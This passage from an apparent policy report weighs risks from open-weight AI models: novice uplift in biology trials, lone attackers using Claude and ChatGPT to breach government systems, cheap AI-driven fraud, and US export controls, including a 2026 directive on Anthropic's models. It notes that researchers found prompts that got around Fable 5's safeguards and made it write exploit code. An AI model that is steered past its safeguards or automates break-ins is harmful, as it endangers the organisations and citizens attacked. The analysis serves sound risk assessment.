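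However, some of the difference may be an artefact of testing that exaggerates the lag. People who run private tests often use independent companies to host open models, so that the developer doesn't see the questions, and these companies sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI has had access to part of one supposedly private mathematics test, which could have made closed models look better. If testers try more closed models than open ones, a closed model is also more likely to reach a given score early by luck.

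It is also hard to convert a gap in scores into months. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, yet Epoch's average lag is four months. Both figures can be right because other companies also advanced the frontier between those releases. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, it scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. By April the best closed models were already several points higher, and nobody could know how long open models would take to match them.

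All of these lags measure how old a closed model is when an open one catches up with it, so they leave out every closed model that is still ahead. They also count from the closed model's public release, although its developer may have been using it internally for months. Private tests are probably the better guide to general ability for predicting when a new danger will spread, because a real target, unlike a public test question, won't have been published beforehand. For computer attacks, AISI's measurements are more relevant than either public or private tests of general ability.

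### Will open models fall further behind?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and supports open models, expects them to fall further behind closed models in overall ability. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, many people feared that an open-weight equivalent would soon follow. Lambert (2026), in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, replied that they were assuming the lag was fixed and the same for every skill. He estimated that open models gain a capability six to 18 months after a closed developer has it internally.

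His main reason was scale. He guessed that leading closed models had three to five trillion parameters and that Mythos might have about eight, while the largest open models had about one. Larger models bring new engineering problems, and closed developers also build elaborate software around their models that doesn't come with downloaded weights. He made an exception for narrow coding skills, which developers can improve a great deal with public data, but he was unsure how much of computer security falls into that category.

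Lambert's exception has held up better than his main prediction. An open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated attacks within about seven months of his article, near the short end of his range. The evidence on general ability is mixed. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and had grown since, which fits his main prediction. But Epoch AI's average lag for 2026 was only four months, and Raschka's figure for December was even shorter, so those indexes do not show open models falling behind overall.

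Lambert also argued that downloading a model of this size is much easier than running it. He estimated that one like Mythos would need about 100 high-end chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, which would exclude most of the people able to download it. AISI's figure of $42 per successful attack makes that obstacle look smaller. A hosting company can split the cost of expensive machines among many customers, but it can also notice what they are doing. An attacker who wants to avoid being noticed has to rent or buy the machines, and then Lambert's estimate is closer to the real cost.

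## How much harm can small actors do with AI so far?

Open-weight models can now carry out a complete simulated attack on a computer network, but that is only indirect evidence of what people do with them. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, people working alone used AI to break into government and company systems, sometimes to demand a ransom. In biology, AI makes novices much better at written tasks, but the largest laboratory trial found that it did not clearly help them complete a series of experiments. That trial used models from mid-2025, which are far less capable than the best current models.

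Tests of a model on its own, such as the simulated attacks, measure how much it could help a user who gets the most out of it. They don't show whether an ordinary user would ask the right questions, notice wrong answers or succeed in acting on right ones. Controlled trials address this by giving AI to some participants and comparing them with others who don't have it. But researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they substitute harmless tasks. Recorded incidents involve real attackers and victims, but nobody knows what those attackers would have managed without AI, and the record contains only attacks that someone noticed, linked to AI and made public.

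### Biology on paper

The best models overtook most specialists on written tests some time ago. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that come up during laboratory experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, reports that the leading model got 43.8% of the questions right, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. Models could also write in seconds a detailed laboratory protocol that would take an expert several hours. They still struggled with some longer tasks, such as designing a piece of DNA from start to finish.

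Novices with AI do much better on dual-use biology tasks than novices without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between access to AI and access to only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one coding task, with or without AI. Across eight sets of tasks, participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data, ran from 2.63 to 6.87.

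Expert scores without AI were available for four of the eight sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, so this doesn't mean that the novices had become as good as experts. Models working alone also often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the participants added little and sometimes made the answers worse. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

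The AI Security Institute found an effect of similar size when it asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Those with AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the result would imply that about 34% of the AI group did, rather than 47%.

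*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two 2024 trials of older models, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts. Neither found a significant effect. By 2025, an Anthropic trial found that Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues write that this finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to classify the model as needing stricter safety measures. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent planning trial, which the developer ran before releasing its model. That trial was too small to give a significant result.

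### Biology in the laboratory

A participant in a written trial can copy the model's answer, but a participant in a laboratory trial has to handle the cells, notice when something looks wrong and work out what to do next.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and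 had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

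So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a moderate benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis, but the estimate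 fits a modest benefit better than a large one.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI group's opinion of AI fell between the second week and the eighth. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

A smaller trial had a result more favourable to AI, but it was too small to be conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, and one of the five without it did. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still arise by chance about 26% of the time. An earlier version of the set-up used a model that could process video and sound,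 and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the machines did not have.

Wrong advice also explains part of the result in the larger trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials for assembling DNA. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that inexperience with laboratory work was the main problem. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces of DNA, and then used them. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a method that could work, so the success rate at the laboratory work itself may have been as high as 41%.

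Choosing those pieces can be done on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the important mistakes they identified. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect. But the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so correcting everyone else's choices might not have brought them up to 41%. Assembling the DNA was also only one of the three core tasks. The AI Security Institute says that novices with AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but without a comparison group, these studies can't show how much the AI helped.

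### What advice cannot supply

Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and all the materials. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would have to obtain both without attracting attention, and some companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists further obstacles, including safe handling, environmental conditions and running an organisation competently. Someone who had a dangerous agent would also need to be able to spread it.

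A large improvement in one step may still leave the whole project unlikely to succeed. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of producing a workable plan, and a 10% chance each of getting the materials, completing the laboratory work and releasing the result effectively. The overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 5,000. If AI raises the chance of a workable plan to 80%, the overall chance rises to one in 1,250. Even a perfect plan would raise it only to one in 1,000. The fourfold increase still matters if many people try. Over 1,000 attempts, it would raise the chance of at least one success from 18% to 55%. Real obstacles are not independent, but a 4.16-fold effect on written tasks doesn't translate directly into 4.16 times as many attacks.

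Specialists disagree about how long inexperience will hold people back. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues against grouping all practical skills together, because some take days to learn and others take years.

| Skill | Time to acquire, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a protocol in order and on time | weeks to months |
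| Recognising common failures | weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to other conditions | months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document describes | years |

They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the easier skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already have. The trial supports this claim for cell growing, where more than half of the internet group succeeded within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be harder because people usually learn it from a mentor. The trial gives less support to the claim for the full sequence, which about 94% of participants failed to finish even with the materials and laboratory provided.

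Machines may take over some of the manual laboratory work. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a laboratory called AutoDNA, where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and operate the equipment. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that users of such a laboratory need less expertise. But people still built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals. A low-resource actor couldn't easily build such a laboratory, but might pay to use one.

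Forecasters also expect obstacles outside the laboratory to limit the danger. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before seeing the trial's results, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks. Virologists overestimated the most, with a median of 40%. Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results.

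The survey then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. This raised the median estimate of the chance of an outbreak to 0.7%, so the forecasters expected a fivefold effect in the laboratory to roughly double the risk outside it. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a real repeat in 2026. That forecast may be too low, because they made it before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from mistakes that newer models don't make.

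All the participants in these laboratory trials were novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trained biologist who lacks one speciality is much more likely to manage the practical steps than the undergraduates in Boston were, so the trials may have tested the people in whose hands AI advice is least dangerous. But there are far fewer such biologists than novices.

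### Break-ins by one person

An AI agent can carry out many of the steps of a computer attack itself, and such attacks don't require a laboratory. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacker had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data and extort the victims. According to Fox News, the hacker attacked at least 17 organisations, and the model automated nearly every stage of the campaign. The Star's *Anthropic says attacker used AI tool in widespread hacks* (2025) reported that the victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and that the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic concluded that one user could now operate like a whole criminal team.

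A larger theft took place in Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026), researchers at the security company Gambit found that an attacker had broken into at least nine public bodies, taken over hundreds of internal systems and stolen 195 million citizen records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so many must appear in more than one record. The attacker combined manual work with AI. Claude executed 75% of the attack commands, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 reports on what the attacker had found, according to Barrientos's *Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Breach Multiple Government Agencies*.

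The share of commands the attacker issued is a poor measure of how much skill they still needed. A person who issued only one command in four could have made the most important decisions, such as which systems to enter and what to do when the model got stuck. The attacker clearly knew some manual techniques. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can help one capable person do much more, but weak evidence that it can turn a beginner into a hacker.

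In a third case, AI mainly made the attacker faster. A lone attacker used AI to break into a global organisation's cloud systems and attempt extortion within 72 hours, according to the security company Sygnia. ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) says an attack this complex would normally take one person several weeks. If AI cuts an attack from three weeks to three days, the same person can attempt seven times as many in a year. The number of victims can then grow even without more hackers or a higher success rate.

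It is harder to know how much damage these attackers would have done without AI. One person could carry out a very large data theft before comparable AI tools existed. In 2019, a former Amazon engineer working alone stole data on about 106 million people from the bank Capital One. According to accounts of the recent cases, AI made the attacks faster and more automated, which could make such thefts more common.

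We should also keep these cases apart from state campaigns, because a state can supply experts, time and infrastructure that a lone criminal lacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that the same coding tool had been used in a campaign against roughly 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Industry-wide figures often mix the two. The security company CrowdStrike reported that attackers using AI expanded their operations by 89% in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Google has described criminals and others using AI agents to steal passwords, compromise software suppliers and extort companies, as summarised in OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026). Neither source separates small groups from governments, so we can't use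 them to work out how much low-resource actors contributed.

The record probably also leaves out many cases. The developers of Claude and GPT-4.1 could review what the attackers had asked for, but if an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, investigators may never learn that AI was involved. The number of publicly known cases could therefore stay low even as more attackers use AI.

### Small models and cheap fraud

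Fraud and disinformation need much less capable models than network attacks do. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the think tank RAND, used test results for over 5,000 open models to measure how fast models of a given ability were shrinking. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and other skills. The model size needed to average 35% fell to about a tenth of what it had been a year earlier. That isn't a very high score, since the best model averaged 52%. Developers may also have tuned their models to do well on the tests.

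Puri then estimated how much compute campaigns based on real cases would need, including automated posts about the Brexit vote and an email scam that had taken millions of dollars from a company. Puri broke each campaign down into the text, images and speech it required, and measured how much computation a chip did to generate them using models with under 30 billion parameters. To allow for uncertainty, Puri ran a simulation that varied factors such as the length of a cloned voice message. Most of the campaigns could run on a single high-end consumer computer or a single older data-centre chip. Ten of the older chips, which cost thousands of dollars in total on eBay, would be more than enough for any of them.

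This is good evidence that compute would not hold back such campaigns. Ordinary work, such as predicting protein shapes or training a system that recommends products, needed more compute than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop fraudsters would also stop many businesses and researchers. But Puri didn't run the campaigns, and concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size could carry them out. A fraudster also needs accounts, victims and a way to receive the money. Puri does cite experiments on how convincing AI-generated content is. In these, a model with seven billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and people recognised fake images or audio only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

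Whether this counts as large-scale harm depends on whether we add up the victims of different criminals. The FBI put US losses from scams using business email at $2.9 billion in 2023, about 0.01% of the country's economic output that year. Such scams existed long before generative AI, and no single fraudster came close to doing damage on a national scale. If thousands of people each defraud a few companies, the total can be large without any of them having a dangerous capability as defined at the start.

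The distinction also matters for policy because losses from fraud build up through many separate crimes. Banks and police can see the trend and adjust before it becomes catastrophic, whereas a successful biological attack might come without warning. The Mexican theft falls somewhere in between. One person took records covering a large part of the country's population, but hospitals and power stations kept running, and the worst consequences depend on what happens to the data.

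### The dispute over terrorism

Analysts disagree about whether AI will make terrorism much more destructive. CSIS expects AI's effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorists tend to prefer methods they know will work, because a failed experiment wastes money and can expose the group to the police. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade. Many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation, problems that an AI model can't remove. CSIS therefore predicts a modest increase in the competence of less skilled attackers.

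Recent cases mostly fit this description. The Islamic State's branch in Khorasan has broadcast fake news bulletins with AI-generated presenters, and has reportedly trained its propagandists to use AI since 2023. At least one group affiliated with al-Qaeda has offered a guide to using chatbots to radicalise recruits. In the most violent case that CSIS describes, Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make the device. If so, ChatGPT increased the suspect's capabilities only to the extent that it added something the videos didn't.

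Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center take the possibility of a much larger attack more seriously. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors imagine that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack has happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have contributed. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Publishing the predictions in advance is useful because almost any explanation can look obvious after an attack. But the predictions don't estimate how likely an attack is, and several years without one would not necessarily prove them wrong.

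The Belfer Center and CSIS could both be right, since AI might make most terrorists only slightly more effective and still enable one exceptional attack. CSIS relies on what terrorist groups usually do, which is a reasonable guide to most future attacks but a worse guide to the deadliest one. Most groups have shown little interest in biological weapons, but Aum Shinrikyo was an exception. But the September 11 attacks, which killed almost 3,000 people, combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attacks. That supports CSIS's view that even an exceptional attack may not need new technology.

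An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire people who know about terrorism. CSIS's evidence on guns and bombs supports this. But scarce safety staff would then have to cover requests that are much harder to tell apart from ordinary ones, and the worst conventional attack would probably kill far fewer people than a successful pandemic weapon.

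Experts do not agree on the overall danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* left open how much the difficulty of getting materials still limits novices, and later laboratory trials haven't settled the question because they supplied the materials. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts published in June, classes the development and spread of models with dangerous capabilities as a low-probability, high-impact risk. One anonymous participant disagreed, writing that such capabilities were already causing "severe" harm and that even practical precautions could not keep the toll below 100 deaths.

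## What can export controls achieve?

Export controls bar companies from sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad without a government licence. The United States uses them to keep advanced chips from Chinese AI companies. They can delay a foreign developer trying to train a frontier model, but they do little to stop someone who downloads the finished model. Chip controls also don't cover an attacker who buys hardware inside the United States.

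### Why governments control chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. It is detectable, because large training runs take thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects and a government can stop someone from getting them. Officials can also measure it, and its supply chain is very concentrated. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

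Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold, because anyone who has a copy can make more.

Sastry and colleagues also list several limits of export controls. Better algorithms and hardware let developers do more with the chips they can get, and some narrow models could be dangerous without using much compute. Controls encourage buyers to smuggle chips, look for loopholes or build their own supply chain.

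Because of the first limit, a chip control delays a developer from reaching a capability more than it prevents it from doing so. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, halving a developer's compute delays it by just under five months. The delay would be longer if the controls also kept the developer from learning the latest methods.

Sastry and colleagues recommend that controls exempt small amounts of compute, partly to protect privacy. They accept that governments will probably need other policies for small-scale uses that pose major risks. The exemption would cover almost every low-resource actor.

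### The rules in force

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

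In January 2026, BIS (2026) relaxed the rules for chips of this class. Its default had been to refuse licences to sell them to China, but it now considers applications case by case if the chips' TPP is below 21,000 and their memory speed is below a set limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the TPP limit. In May, BIS told exporters that they also need a licence to supply these chips to the operations of Chinese-headquartered companies outside China.

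Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba. BIS said a rule that took effect on 19 November was meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on physical shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that pool their work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting its chips among linked sites. The rule also applies if an operator changes its customers after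 the chips arrive. Operators that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS fears that buyers will pass them on. Buyers headquartered in the United States are largely exempt from this requirement.

The threshold is low enough to hinder a large developer. If each H200 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 760 of them would take about 220 days to complete the 5.8 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. Completing the number that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5 would take them nearly seven years. But the rule depends on what the exporter knows, and a middleman can hide who the final customer is.

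In early December, Congress was close to adding more controls. Legislators had moved in July to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). By 8 December the House text included all three, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which also reported that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days.

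The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Match Act deals with the machines that make chips. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a safeguard that reveals whether a buyer has diverted them, such as a location check or periodic audits. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, reviewed the version that a House committee passed in March in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version gave the government up to a year to impose the safeguards and did not require inspections to be unannounced. The second problem matters more, because a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can bring the chips back for the inspection.

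### The June 2026 directive

The government also tried applying export controls to AI models themselves. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Officials learned of Amazon's report. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

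On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign employees at its offices in the United States. The letter took effect immediately and, according to Anthropic, did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

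Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure then regained access to the model. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. More than 99% of the time, it blocks the technique that Amazon found, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

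The directive quickly controlled one large developer, but it probably did little to hold back attackers. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have done the same thing with another model. Meanwhile, some American defenders went two weeks without Mythos 5.

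*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be true, but the government lifted the restriction only after Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards, so officials may have used it to force that change.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

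The Commerce Department relied on two legal provisions. One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give some factual basis for using the second provision, but reports finding no precedent for applying it to every foreign person.

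It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a customer abroad types a prompt and gets an answer. Tech Policy Press notes that the customer gains access to the model, but the weights generally stay in the United States.

Under US law, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States has made a *deemed export* to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 doesn't fit this definition, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS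 doesn't already have it.

Commerce could reply that users can take something from a hosted model through distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way. The Harvard article compares this to working backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, which is slow and difficult but possible. The rules still exclude finished programs from deemed exports. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that a particular answer could count as controlled technology if someone needed it to build a controlled item. That would fit an answer containing weapon designs better than it fits the June letter, which covered all of both models.

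Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, but that did not settle what counts as an export. The November chip rule largely avoids the issue by requiring a licence to send chips to certain data centres, so BIS doesn't have to show that renting out the chips is an export.

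The November rule also formally removed a control category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. According to Perkins Coie, the category covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and excluded open-weight models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says most of the models the company released in 2026 took less compute than that, so the category would not have covered them.

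### The encryption precedent

Export controls have long applied to software and unpublished technical data as well as physical goods, as Tech Policy Press notes in discussing the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s. The United States then controlled strong encryption software much as it controlled weapons. Netscape, for example, offered a browser with 128-bit keys at home and one with 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to break a message protected by such a key.

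US export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann gave away an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. Supporters later took PGP's source code out of the country as printed books, which the controls didn't cover, and scanned the pages in Europe.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the code was protected speech. The court decided to rehear the case, but in January 2000, before it did, the government relaxed most of the export controls on encryption.

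The controls did have an effect, although this history is often taken as proof that controlling software is futile. Millions of people abroad used weaker products for years, because most customers don't look for a better program. The weak products also caused problems long afterwards. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on the short encryption keys used in export products.

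Anyone can copy a published AI model, just as anyone can copy encryption software. But a small team could write an encryption program on ordinary computers, while training a frontier model takes compute that governments can restrict. The encryption case is therefore better evidence about what happens after publication than about whether governments can slow training. The legal precedent also may not apply to model weights, since people can read source code to understand a method but can't read a trillion weights that way.

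### Which controls still work after publication?

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still help, "but only at the right chokepoints". That means acting before publication or controlling something other than the weights themselves. The table compares the possible points of control, based on the evidence so far.

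| What the government controls | Effect on a foreign large developer | Effect on someone with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | slows domestic chip production | almost none |
| Advanced chips | reduces compute for training | small, because running a model takes far fewer chips |
| Large-scale rental abroad | closes off a substitute for owning chips | small, because most use is below the threshold |
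| Hosted access | makes distillation harder | none |
| Published weights | little | little, because copies already exist |

The thresholds explain much of the difference. Lambert estimated that a model the size of Mythos would need about 100 high-end chips to run. A hundred H200s provide about 13% of the compute at which the November rule begins to apply. Many open-weight models need far fewer chips.

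Some people want to restrict published weights anyway. Lawfare reported that by the summer of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that sanctions over Chinese models were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. The reporter Tony Peng, quoted by Tech Policy Press, argues that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, since criminals would download the models regardless. The article compares his argument to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns.

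The gun comparison is partly right. A law that people can break may still make a dangerous thing less convenient to get, as the encryption controls did. But unlike a gun dealer's limited stock, one copy of a model can supply everyone. The inconvenience would probably deter casual users more than the few determined people who matter most for catastrophic harm. It would also burden defenders, who are more likely to obey the law.

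Another gap in export controls is that they sort people by nationality or location. Just Security notes that controls on open models would do little about misuse at home. They would also require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access as it now exists. No export rule would have stopped the lone Capital One thief mentioned earlier, who was a former engineer at an American company.

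Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* recommends strengthening monitoring and security where people use AI, such as in cloud services, instead of focusing on export controls. That is sensible for hosted models, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines doesn't use those services.

### Do slower Chinese developers mean weaker open models?

Chip controls might still affect small actors indirectly. Most small actors depend on what companies such as Moonshot and Z.AI publish, so controls that slow those companies could delay dangerous capabilities everywhere. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that well-designed controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to train frontier AI.

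Some recent reporting suggests that export controls could slow the release of Chinese AI models. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These claims come from unnamed people who know the companies' plans.

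Less frequent releases would give defenders more time, even if each new model was as close to the frontier as before. Suppose Moonshot is the only company publishing strong models, and each one is five months behind the frontier when it appears. If it publishes a new model every six months, the lag grows to 11 months just before the next release and averages eight. If it publishes one a year, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11, so defenders would gain about three months on average. They would gain less if another developer published in between. American companies can also publish weights, and the chip rules don't slow them down.

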